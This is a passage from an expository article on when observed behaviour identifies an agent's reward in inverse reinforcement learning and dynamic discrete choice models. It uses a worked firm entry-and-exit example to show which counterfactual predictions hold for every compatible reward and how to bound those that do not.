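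Villin and colleagues measure the loss from acting on the estimated reward instead of the true one, in the available environment where it is greatest. They prove that this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. For the proof, they assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the researcher knows the weight on entropy. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

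### Environments that are almost the same

The rank condition either holds or fails, which can be misleading with finite data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. The second is the same, except that one action in the bad state raises the chance of staying there by a small amount δ.

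The two environments satisfy the rank condition for any δ above zero. But if δ is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent picks the better action in the bad state about 50.2% of the time. An agent with the opposite reward, which prefers the bad state, would pick it about 49.8% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 50,000 observations in that state for this difference to reach twice the standard error. With less data, the reversed reward can easily appear to fit both environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that using the reversed reward would lead to poor decisions in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to remain in the good state.

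The same thing happens in the firm example if entry in the second market succeeds 99% of the time instead of half the time. Suppose the researcher estimates the entry probability in the first market as 0.546 when it is really 0.534, a typical error with about 1,600 observations. If the second market's success rate is 50%, the recovered scrap value is 2.14, close to the true value of 2. If it is 99%, the recovered value is 7.6. The calculation divides the error by 1 − p, the probability that entry in the second market fails, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

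Cao and colleagues also warn that errors in the estimated policy and transition probabilities will have a large effect if the equations are close to having extra solutions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this closeness with principal angles, which measure how far apart two environments' sets of shaping terms are. Excluding the constant that both sets share, the angle between the firm's two markets is about 12 degrees when half of entrants succeed and 0.2 degrees when 99% do.

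A reward learned from two sufficiently different environments will provably work well under any transition probabilities, provided it explains the demonstrations closely enough. A reward learned from one environment is guaranteed to work well only under small changes to that environment. A second environment therefore helps most when it is quite unlike the first, although an agent is then less likely to have the same reward in both.

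### An agent with a deadline

A single environment sometimes provides enough variation, because an agent with a deadline behaves differently as the deadline approaches. Suppose the firm knows when its market will close, after which it gets nothing. In the last period, only the immediate reward matters, so the log ratio for entering against staying out is −3 and the firm enters with probability 0.047. One period earlier, the log ratio is −0.96 and the probability is 0.277. The increase of 2.04 is the discounted benefit of starting the last period in the market, which the researcher can use to compare the rewards of the two states.

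Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show when this succeeds if each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and the agent can get from any state to any other. Rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, but must stay the same over time. With a long enough horizon, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle the agent can follow. The firm's environment is aperiodic because the firm can stay out for one period and end in the state where it started, which is a cycle of length 1.

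A farmer who makes one choice each spring and another each autumn is in a periodic environment, where every cycle has an even length. If we add 1 to every spring reward and subtract 1/β from every autumn reward, each autumn change cancels the spring change before it in a record that starts in spring. If the record also ends in spring, one change is left over, but it is the same whatever the farmer did. We therefore can't tell from the farmer's choices how spring rewards compare with autumn rewards.

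Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist studying a mouse in a maze should let the mouse stay where it is, which creates a cycle of length 1. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions. Their version also requires that the agent's actions vary enough and that the researcher know the reward the agent receives at the end.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A researcher can also restrict the reward itself. If it depends only on the state, an action matters only because of where it leads, and the softmax rule gives

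log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β(E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,b])

The immediate reward cancels, so choices directly reveal differences in expected future value. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if adding a constant is the only change to V that preserves all the differences.

Unlike an anchor, this restriction can conflict with the data. The firm's choice to be in or out determines its next state, regardless of its current state. If the reward depended only on the state, the firm would therefore choose to be in the market with the same probability from either state. The observed probabilities are 0.534 and 0.894, so no such reward fits. This is expected, since entry costs and scrap values are payments for actions.

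The restriction is central to the best-known claim that a learned reward will transfer to new environments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Deep PQR uses to estimate the policy, recovers rewards robust to changes in the transition probabilities, and that it greatly outperforms earlier methods when the environment changes. It gives each move from s to s' a score with two parts, a reward g and a potential h:

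f(s,s') = g(s) + βh(s') − h(s)

The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where π is the imitator's policy. The imitator then adjusts its policy so that the classifier misclassifies its moves as the expert's. When the imitator matches the expert exactly, the optimal classifier outputs one half for every move, so f equals log π(a|s).

Kang explains what this achieves. If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a certain outcome, log π(a|s) is also equal to r(s) + βV(s') − V(s). Let G = g − r and H = h − V be the errors in the two parts of the score. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

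G(s) − H(s) + βH(s') = 0

for every possible move. If two states can both follow the same state, H must be equal in them. If a chain of such links joins all the states, H is the same number k everywhere and G is (1−β)k. The method has then found the true reward up to a constant.

Kang shows that this argument needs all four of its restrictions. The first is that the reward depends only on the state. If g may also depend on the action, it can compensate for any h, so all the shaped rewards return to the set.

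When outcomes are uncertain, the score depends on which state comes next, but log π(a|s) does not, so the two may never match. Replacing h(s') with its average solves that problem, but different state values can still produce the same behaviour. Suppose a safe action leads to a medium state and a risky action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. Raising the value of the good state by 1 and lowering that of the bad state by 1 does not change the agent's choice. Cao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by requiring as many actions with independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

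The third restriction is that the links must join all the states. In the farmer's case, spring states follow only autumn states, and autumn states only spring states, so no link joins the two seasons and each has its own unknown constant. Cao and colleagues add that even links joining every state aren't enough when transitions are random, since an agent with only one available action reveals nothing about its reward.

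Finally, training must continue until the imitator matches the expert. If it stops earlier, the score partly reflects the imitator's policy and may not equal the expert's log probabilities.

Even perfect training recovers only the expert's choice probabilities, which simpler methods can also estimate. The assumption that rewards depend only on the state turns those probabilities into a reward. This assumption is plausible for a robot that has to reach a location, but much less so for a firm or a shopper, whose actions cost money.

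### Recovering the discount factor as well

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that most economic studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values. With X states, a researcher needs at least X + 1 further pieces of information to recover both the reward and the discount factor, one more than when the discount factor is known.

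Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that, once the reward of an anchor action is fixed, knowing that two state-action pairs have equal rewards narrows the discount factor to a few isolated values. If two situations give the same immediate reward but have different prospects, any difference in behaviour reflects how much the agent cares about the future.

A false anchor can distort the estimate of the discount factor, β. With the reward for being out fixed at zero, the firm's recovered profit was 2.14 − 1.48β. If its accounts show the true profit of 1, the researcher will conclude that β is about 0.77. The true β is 0.9, and the error comes entirely from ignoring the scrap value.

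Hao and colleagues avoid this by leaving the scrap value free. In their model of entry and exit, the researcher knows the operating profit, and some outside condition, such as demand, changes that profit without changing any costs or the scrap value. They set only the reward for staying out to zero. Let L be the log ratio for entering against staying out, and let Δ be the amount by which high demand raises this period's profit. In the next period, a firm that is in the market is better off than one that is out by

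scrap value + log π(stay out|Out) − log π(exit|In)

Call the last two terms together G. The scrap value doesn't depend on demand, so it cancels when the researcher compares high demand with low demand:

L(high) − L(low) = Δ + β(E[G|high] − E[G|low])

Everything here except β is known or observable. For example, suppose high demand raises profit by 1, the log ratio by 1.45 and the expected value of G by 0.5. Then β is (1.45 − 1)/0.5 = 0.9, whatever the equipment is worth.

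This method recovers the discount factor but leaves the entry cost and scrap value undetermined. Hao and colleagues recover both by assuming that fixed costs and entry costs are proportional to an observed measure of cost. They also use restrictions, such as requiring that profits rise with prices or show diminishing returns, which usually give a range for the discount factor instead of a single value.

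They applied the approach to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, the single assumption that the payoff rises with market profitability limits the discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848. The whole range is below the values most studies assume.

These restrictions are also factual assumptions. If used equipment sells for more when demand is high, the scrap value no longer cancels, and the researcher will mistake higher resale prices for patience. Still, such assumptions are often easier to defend than a scrap value of exactly zero, because they concern how a payoff varies, not its level.

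### Whether the agent has the same reward everywhere

The main objection to using several environments is that the reward might change between them. Assuming that it stays the same is reasonable when one person moves the same object across surfaces with different friction. It is riskier when the data come from different firms in different markets, or from groups that discount the future differently and may differ in other ways too.

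The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, it is possible that no single reward fits both environments. The firm's two markets provide four probabilities but only three unknown differences between rewards, so the researcher can make one check by calculating the operating profit separately from each market and comparing the results. The results would differ if the profit, and nothing else, differed between the markets.

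But this check would miss a difference in the cost of entry. Suppose entry costs 4 in the first market and 5 in the second. One reward still fits both markets perfectly, with an entry cost of 6.2, a scrap value of 4.2 and a profit of 1.2. The estimated entry cost is higher than the true cost in either market. Apart from that cost, the markets differ only in what happens after entry, so the researcher can't distinguish a change in the reward for entering from a change in what follows entry.

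The reward for an action can also change while the agent's goals stay the same. Suppose failed entrants in the second market can sell their equipment for 2 in the following period. The firm values money as before, but entering now brings an extra 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 on average. A researcher who overlooks these sales will find a scrap value of 0, an entry cost of 2 and a profit of 0.8. Setting the scrap value to zero gave the same wrong numbers, but this time they fit two markets.

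Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and Villin and colleagues allow experts to be imperfect. Their guarantees still hold, with an added error that depends on how far the experts fall short of optimal behaviour under the shared reward. The guarantees therefore cover small differences in reward between environments, since an expert with a slightly different reward will behave almost optimally under the shared one. Applying them this way requires some idea of how large the differences are, which the demonstrations may not reveal.

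A third market can be a better check if it differs in something other than entry, such as how long a sale takes. In the example with entry costs of 4 and 5, the false reward overstates the scrap value by 2.2, so it would probably mispredict how firms respond to slower sales. The researcher could then reject it, provided that the third market had the same reward as at least one of the others.

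## Which predictions are the same for every compatible reward

Some predictions are the same for every compatible reward, so they don't require extra data or restrictions to narrow the set. For these predictions, a researcher who sets a scrap value to zero can defend the forecast without having to justify that assumption. For other predictions, the choice of compatible reward can change whether entry is predicted to rise or fall.

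In *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) list eight studies that set a firm's scrap value to zero and four that set its fixed cost of operating to zero, because behaviour doesn't separate these from the entry cost. They show that setting them to zero doesn't distort the predicted effect of a policy that adds a known amount to the firm's payoffs, but can reverse the predicted effect of other changes, including a change in how the price of land evolves.

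Norets and Tang reached similar conclusions in 2014, and Arcidiacono and Miller extended them in 2020 to agents with more than two actions and to short records of behaviour, according to Kalouptsidi and colleagues. In 2021, Kalouptsidi and colleagues added a test that applies to almost any counterfactual.

### When the unknown rewards cancel

Choose one action as a reference and call it J. It resembles an anchor, except that its rewards stay unknown. Let r_J be the list of its rewards, one for each state, and let r_a be the same list for another action a. Let F_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Every compatible reward satisfies r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s')|s,a], which in matrix form is

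r_a = log π_a + (I − βF_a)V

where I is the identity matrix. Solving the equation for action J gives V = (I − βF_J)⁻¹(r_J − log π_J). Substituting this V into the equation for action a gives

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a

A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹

b_a = log π_a − A_a log π_J

A researcher can calculate A_a and b_a from the observed policy and transition probabilities, so r_J is the only unknown on the right.

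For the firm, let J be the action of being out of the market. The formula then becomes

r(Out, enter) = 1.9 r(Out, stay out) − 0.9 r(In, exit) − 1.2

r(In, stay in) = 0.9 r(Out, stay out) + 0.1 r(In, exit) + 0.8

Setting both unknown rewards to zero gives the anchored rewards from before, −1.2 for entering and 0.8 for staying in. Setting the exit reward to its true value of 2 gives the true rewards, −3 and 1.

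Now suppose a policy replaces each r_a with M_a r_a + g_a. The list g_a contains known payments, and the matrix M_a rescales or mixes the old rewards of that action. The policy may also change the transition probabilities or the discount factor, which turns A_a into a new matrix Ã_a. The relation between the two actions' rewards must hold in the new situation as well. Writing it out and replacing r_a with A_a r_J + b_a gives

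(M_aA_a − Ã_aM_J) r_J + M_a b_a + g_a − Ã_a g_J = b̃_a

The right-hand side, b̃_a, is the counterpart of b_a and depends on the new choice probabilities. Once the left-hand side is known for every action, there is only one set of choice probabilities that solves these equations. The unknown r_J drops out when

M_aA_a = Ã_aM_J

for every action other than J. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the compatible rewards all predict the same behaviour if and only if this condition holds. They give longer versions for policies that mix the rewards of different actions and for nonlinear changes. A nonlinear change rarely passes, because the condition then has to hold at every compatible reward.

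The condition has an economic interpretation. Behaviour determines how much more the agent would earn by taking one action forever rather than another. A firm that starts outside the market earns −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 more by always being in than by always being out. The anchored reward gives the same difference, −1.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 6. If a researcher can calculate the new differences from the old ones without knowing r_J, they can predict the new behaviour.

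### Known payments, and adding or removing an action

A grant of 2 to every entrant passes the test because it leaves both M matrices equal to the identity and doesn't change A_a. The true rewards become 0 for staying out, −1 for entering, 1 for staying in and 2 for exiting. Each choice gives a firm inside the market 2 more than it gives a firm outside, so V(In) exceeds V(Out) by 2. The log ratio for being in against being out is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 in either state.

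Under the anchored reward, the grant makes being in the market worth 0.8 in both states and being out worth zero. The two states then have equal values, and the log ratio is again 0.8. Under both rewards, the predicted probability that a firm enters therefore rises from 0.534 to 0.690. The predicted probability that a firm already in the market stays falls from 0.894 to 0.690, because a firm that leaves can come back more cheaply.

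The payments can be any size and can differ between states and actions, but the researcher must be able to specify them before estimating the reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give college tuition subsidies and bonuses for teachers in rural India as examples from published work.

Predicted behaviour after an action is removed is also the same for every compatible reward, if the removal doesn't change the rewards or transition probabilities of the other actions. Economists have used such predictions to study how people would retire without social security, or what patients would do if they couldn't switch medicines.

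The same reasoning covers a ban in a single state. Suppose the government forbids firms to leave the market. Under the true reward, a firm that enters earns 1 a period forever, so entering is worth −3 + 9 = 6. Under the anchored reward, entering is worth −1.2 + 7.2 = 6. The predicted entry probability is 0.489 under both rewards, slightly below the original 0.534.

Removing an action sometimes removes states too. If the state records the agent's last action, the agent can no longer reach the state that follows a removed action. The researcher then has to decide how to reassign the probability of reaching that state, and the prediction may depend on r_J. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the prediction still doesn't depend on r_J in a common case, where the state consists of the last action and conditions that the agent can't affect.

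Adding an action is harder, because the researcher has to supply its reward and transition probabilities. Predictions about how often the new action is chosen generally differ between compatible rewards unless its payoff is a weighted average of existing ones. For example, suppose a broker offers to toss a coin and put the firm in the market if it lands heads. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are then halfway between their values for being in and being out. The predicted frequency of using the broker is the same under every compatible reward, even if the broker charges a known fee.

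### Percentages, borrowed rewards and new transition probabilities

Entry costs 4 under the true reward and 2 under the anchored reward, so a refund of half the entry cost is worth 2 and 1 respectively. With the refund, the true reward predicts an entry probability of 0.690, the same as with the grant of 2, while the anchored reward predicts 0.609.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that predictions about percentage changes in rewards generally differ between compatible rewards. For the predictions to be the same, a change that multiplies the reward for one action in a state has to multiply the reward for every other action in that state by the same number. If the multiplier differs between states, the transition probabilities also have to satisfy special conditions. If every state has a different multiplier, these conditions require that the agent's actions have no effect on the next state,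 so the problem is no longer dynamic.

They apply the test to Rust's bus engines. Rust varied the cost of replacement to trace a demand curve for new engines. Suppose the replacement cost can depend on the old engine's mileage, and higher wages for mechanics raise it by 10% at every mileage. The compatible rewards then imply different numbers of replacements by Zurcher. Rust gets a single prediction by assuming that the replacement cost is constant and that a new engine has zero maintenance cost, so his demand curve depends on those assumptions. If the replacement cost instead rose by a known amount, measured in the units of the reward, all the compatible rewards would imply the same number of replacements.

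Researchers also commonly predict how one group of agents would behave if it had the rewards of another. Economists have done this with the entry costs of dentists in areas with a shortage of health workers, and of cement plants before and after a change in environmental law. These predictions always fail when the researcher replaces the rewards for only some actions.

Suppose that in a second market entry costs 3 and used equipment is worthless. If firms in the first market faced this entry cost instead of their own cost of 4, their entry probability would rise to 0.609. A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero in both markets estimates entry costs of 2 and 3, and so predicts that the first market's entry cost would rise and its entry probability would fall to 0.466. If the researcher instead replaces all of the first market's rewards with the second's, and the two markets have the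 same transition probabilities, the prediction is safe, but it is only that firms in the first market would behave as firms in the second already do.

Compatible rewards usually give different predictions when the transition probabilities change as well, because A_a changes while the M matrices stay at the identity. In the earlier market where half the entrants fail, the unknown scrap value remains in the equation with a coefficient of −0.45, which is minus the discounted chance that an entrant loses its equipment, so the two rewards gave different predictions for that market.

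Changing the discount factor also changes A_a. If β fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the predicted entry probability would be 0.407 under the true reward and 0.481 under the anchored reward.

The table compares the two rewards' predictions. The last two columns show how much the policy changes V(Out), the value of a firm outside the market.

| Change | Entry probability, true reward | Entry probability, anchored reward | Change in value, true reward | Change in value, anchored reward |
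|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant of 2 to each entrant | 0.690 | 0.690 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Ban on exit | 0.489 | 0.489 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Refund of half the entry cost | 0.690 | 0.609 | 4.08 | 1.77 |
| The second market's entry cost | 0.609 | 0.466 | 1.77 | −1.37 |
| Half of entrants fail | 0.373 | 0.462 | −2.96 | −1.43 |

Some of these failures would occur even if actions didn't affect the next state. In that case, A_a would be the identity matrix and the condition would reduce to M_a = M_J. A change in the transition probabilities would then pass automatically, as long as actions still didn't affect the next state. Halving the reward for one action and leaving the others alone would still fail, because choices reveal only differences between rewards, even in a static model, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

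Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only a few kinds of change to the rewards are certain to give the same prediction for every compatible reward, whatever the transition probabilities are. Such a change can add known amounts to the rewards, multiply them all by one number, add one number to them all, or combine these. When predictions differ between compatible rewards, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on them in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

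### Gains and losses to the agent

Governments often want to know how much a policy would benefit people or firms, as well as how they would respond. The level of V differs between compatible rewards, but its change may not. From the earlier formula for V, the change is

(I − βF̃_J)⁻¹(M_J r_J + g_J − log π̃_J) − (I − βF_J)⁻¹(r_J − log π_J)

where F̃_J and π̃_J are the new transition and choice probabilities for the reference action. If the new behaviour is already known, r_J drops out of this expression when

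M_J = (I − βF̃_J)(I − βF_J)⁻¹

A policy meets this second condition if it does not change the rescaling or the transition probabilities of the reference action. Known payments therefore meet both conditions, and the grant of 2 is worth 4.08 to a firm outside the market under either reward. A percentage change meets both only if it is zero.

Compatible rewards can predict the same behaviour after a change but different gains from it. For example, if every reward doubles while the taste shocks stay the same size, the firm enters with probability 0.711 under both the true and anchored rewards. But a firm already in the market gains 8.96 under the true reward and 6.96 under the anchored one. The difference is the scrap value of 2, which works like a deposit that the firm has already paid. The deposit doubles only under the true reward, because the anchored reward has none.

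### Assuming a formula for part of the reward

Most applied studies assume more than a softmax rule. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider a formula that covers many of them. They divide the state into a part k that the agent's choices control, such as whether the firm is already in the market, and a part w that it can't affect, such as demand. The reward for action a is

r(a,k,w) = θ₀(a,k) + Z(a,w)θ₁(a,k)

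Z is a known measure of returns, such as revenue minus the cost of labour and materials. The coefficient θ₁ determines how strongly the agent responds to it, and θ₀ covers entry costs, fixed costs and scrap values.

If w takes at least three values and changes the expected returns enough, behaviour determines θ₁. It doesn't determine θ₀, but the formula leaves fewer unknowns. A firm that can be in or out of a market with three levels of demand has six states, so there are six free numbers without the formula and two with it, one for each value of k.

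With the formula, more predictions are the same for every compatible reward. A researcher can predict the effect of higher returns, because θ₁ is known, and can also predict what happens if demand becomes more volatile. The unknown entry costs and scrap values don't depend on demand, so a change in how demand moves affects only the part of the reward that the researcher knows. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, most published predictions about changed transition probabilities are of this kind. Predictions about the controlled part of the state, such as how often entrants succeed, still generally depend on which compatible reward the researcher uses.

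A firm can't control the price of land any more than it controls demand, but the price of land can affect parts of the reward that behaviour leaves undetermined. In Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's example, a hotel chain buys land when it enters a town and sells it when it leaves, so the price affects the entry cost and the scrap value, which are both undetermined. Whether every compatible reward gives the same prediction therefore depends on whether the researcher knows how the price affects the reward.

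The protection therefore depends on the formula being right, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite evidence that it can be wrong. In 2014, Kalouptsidi used the prices of new ships and of ships sold for demolition, and found that scrap values vary dramatically between market states. If scrap values rise with demand, a researcher who assumes they are constant could mispredict the effect of more volatile demand.

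### A numerical study of entry and exit

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested these results on a simulated firm that faces high, medium or low demand. The firm pays 9 to enter and earns nothing until the next period. From then on, it earns a known variable profit minus a fixed cost of 5.5 each period, and it receives a scrap value of 10 if it leaves. The discount factor is 0.95. They calculated the firm's exact choice probabilities, so there was no sampling error. They then recovered its rewards twice, first setting the scrap value to zero and then the fixed cost, as the published studies do.

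| | True reward | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Profit, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Profit, medium demand | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Profit, low demand | −5.33 | −5.83 | 0.17 |

All three columns fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. The large numbers in the last column follow from the discount factor. Leaving out a fixed cost of 5.5 raises profit by 5.5 in each period. To keep behaviour the same, delaying receipt of the scrap value by one period must also cost 5.5 more. That delay costs 5% of the scrap value, so the scrap value has to rise by 5.5/0.05 = 110.

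Kalouptsidi and colleagues then predicted the effects of four changes. The first grants 0.9 to every entrant. The second cuts the entry cost by 10%, which is also worth 0.9 under the true reward. The third makes every level of demand equally likely in each period. The fourth replaces the firm's entry cost with that of a second market, where the true cost is 6. The table shows the predictions at medium demand, where the firm enters with probability 87.5% and stays with probability 80.9% before any change.

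| Change | Prediction | True reward | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of 0.9 | Enters | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| | Stays | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| | Gain to a firm outside | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | Enters | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| | Stays | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| | Gain to a firm outside | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |
| Demand levels equally likely | Enters | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
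| | Stays | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| | Gain to a firm outside | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second market's entry cost | Enters | 95.1% | 90.8% | 100% |
| | Stays | 36.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| | Gain to a firm outside | 19.9 | 6.7 | 483.7 |

For both the grant and the change in demand, the predictions are the same in every column, as the theory requires. This holds for the change in demand because the researcher knows the variable profits and because the other costs don't depend on demand.

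Both anchored columns give the wrong prediction for a 10% cut in the entry cost. With the scrap value set to zero, the firm appears to receive 0.5 when it enters. The cut reduces this payment to 0.45, so the researcher unknowingly predicts the effect of a tax of 0.05. The predicted effects are that entry falls, incumbents stay longer and the firm loses value, but the true effects are the opposite. With the fixed cost set to zero, the cut is worth 11.35, more than the entire true entry cost, so the firm then appears to gain by repeatedly entering and leaving.

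Each wrong prediction is the right prediction for a payment of a different size, because all the compatible rewards give the same predictions for known payments. This also explains the fourth change. The second market's entry cost actually saves the firm 3, but the saving appears to be 1.1 with the scrap value set to zero and 50.5 with the fixed cost set to zero. The first prediction therefore goes in the right direction but not far enough, and the second is absurd.

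Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the errors can be large, but how large depends on the numbers they chose. A careful researcher would probably notice a scrap value of 120 for a firm that never earns more than 13.5 a period. The entry cost of −0.5 is more worrying, because it is easy to mistake for a cost close to zero and it reverses the sign of the prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data on American farmland, where two sets of restrictions led to the same predicted response to higher crop returns but opposite predictions for a fertiliser tax.

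### Several firms in one market

So far a single agent has faced fixed transition probabilities. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that when several firms compete, a firm's best response depends on its rivals' choice probabilities in much the same way as it depends on transition probabilities. A known payment to one firm changes how often that firm enters the market, which affects a rival like a change in the rival's transition probabilities. Predictions about changed transition probabilities generally differ between compatible rewards, so predictions about the known payment may differ too.

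*On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) demonstrates this with two identical firms that decide at the same time whether to be in a market. Entering costs 0.2, and a firm that leaves gets 0.1. A firm alone in the market earns 1.2 a period, but if both firms are in the market, each loses 1.2. The reward can depend on both firms' present and past positions, which gives 16 numbers, but a symmetric equilibrium has only four choice probabilities, so many other rewards fit the same behaviour. The paper's alternative reward is zero unless both firms are active, and its values when both are active are chosen so that it produces exactly the same behaviour.

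They then raise the entry cost by 0.25 for both firms. This is a known payment, which would be safe for a single agent.

| Decision | Before | Rival's behaviour held fixed, either reward | New equilibrium, true reward | New equilibrium, alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter when the rival was out | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.634 | 0.516 |
| Enter when the rival was in | 0.305 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.243 |
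| Stay when the rival was out | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.983 | 0.836 |
| Stay when the rival was in | 0.595 | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.612 |

If the entry cost rises and the rival keeps behaving as before, both rewards predict that the firm becomes less likely to enter and more likely to stay. The predictions differ once the rival responds. Under the true reward, firms become more likely to enter an empty market, because a higher entry cost makes a monopoly safer from new competition. They become less likely to enter under the alternative reward, where a monopoly is worth nothing in itself.

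The disagreement arises because the two rewards have different equilibria after the change, although they had the same one before it. It doesn't arise from the game having several equilibria, since the calculation always selects a symmetric one.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that competition makes nearly every prediction of practical interest depend on which compatible reward the researcher uses. The single-agent test doesn't show in advance whether a prediction depends on that choice, because the new transition probabilities depend on the rivals' new behaviour, which the researcher has to find by solving for the new equilibrium.

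The problem affects many markets that economists study. In the airline study, for example, a known grant to every airline that entered a route would also change how many competitors each airline expected there. The predicted response of one airline, with its rivals' behaviour held fixed, would be the same for every compatible reward, but a government would rarely need that prediction.

The duopoly example is weaker evidence about how badly predictions go wrong in practice. Under the alternative reward, a monopolist earns nothing, and a firm earns the most, 1.51, in the period when a rival joins it. Few economists would accept such a reward for a real market, and requiring that a firm earn at least as much alone as with a competitor would exclude it. The example doesn't show how much predictions would differ across the remaining rewards.

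## Predicting with a set: bounds and worst-case choices

When compatible rewards lead to different predictions of a policy's effect, a researcher can report the lowest and highest. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) showed that few kinds of prediction are the same for every compatible reward, so researchers often need such a range. The range is useful if it is narrow, or if every prediction in it supports the same decision.

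### A refund of half the entry cost

In the earlier refund example, the firm gets back half its entry cost, which depends on the unknown scrap value s. If staying out earns nothing, the entry cost is s + 2 and the operating profit is 0.8 + 0.1s. A dealer in used equipment says the scrap value is between 0 and 4, so the refund is between 1 and 3.

| Scrap value | Refund | Enters | Stays | Share of periods in the market | Gain to a firm outside |
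|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 0 | 0.534 | 0.894 | 83% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.609 | 0.809 | 76% | 1.77 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 69% | 4.08 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.769 | 0.550 | 63% | 7.01 |

With a scrap value of 4, for example, the firm gets 1.2 − 6 + 3 = −1.8 for entering, 1.2 for staying in and 4 for exiting. The soft Bellman equation then gives V(In) − V(Out) = 3.335. The log ratio of entering to staying out is −1.8 + 0.9 × 3.335 = 1.20, so the probability of entry is 0.769. A larger refund always raises this probability, so the lowest and highest values in the dealer's range give the bounds on the prediction, 0.609 and 0.769.

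The researcher can therefore be certain that the refund makes a firm outside the market more likely to enter, but knows only that the increase is between 8 and 23 percentage points.

As with the grant to entrants, firms already in the market leave more readily. The share of periods a firm spends in the market falls from 83% to somewhere between 63% and 76%. A government that wants more firms in the market should reject this scheme, whatever the equipment is worth.

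All of this depends on having limits for the scrap value. Without them, the refund could be a payment or a tax of any size, and the predicted entry probability could be anything between 0 and 1. The limits can come from a dealer or from other sources, such as the firm's accounts. Suppose the accounts show that the firm earns 1.2 a period before fixed costs. Fixed costs can't be negative, so the operating profit is at most 1.2 and the scrap value is at most 4. Other mild assumptions raise the lower limit.

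| Assumption added | Scrap value | Entry probability with the refund |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | 0 to 1 |
| Entry and fixed costs are not negative | −2 to 4 | 0.534 to 0.769 |
| A new entrant's first profit is no more than its entry cost | −1.33 to 4 | 0.558 to 0.769 |
| The scrap value is not negative | 0 to 4 | 0.609 to 0.769 |

In the second row, entry could be free, in which case refunding half its cost would have no effect. The third row's assumption rules out free entry, which is enough to show that the refund raises the probability of entry.

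### Finding the bounds when there are many unknowns

The firm has one unknown number, so a researcher can simply try its possible values. A larger model has one unknown for each state. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a numerical solver to search over a reward r and a new policy π̃ for the highest value of the outcome, and then for the lowest. The reward has to explain the observed behaviour, so it must satisfy the earlier equation r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, along with whatever restrictions the researcher has placed on it. The new policy has to be what an agent with that reward would do after the change, which requires

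M_a r_a + g_a = Ã_a(M_J r_J + g_J) + b̃_a(π̃)

for every action a other than the reference action J.

The restrictions can be equations or inequalities, as long as they are linear in the rewards. The rewards that satisfy them form a convex set, and the predicted behaviour changes continuously across that set. A single outcome, such as the average entry rate, therefore takes every value between its lowest and its highest.

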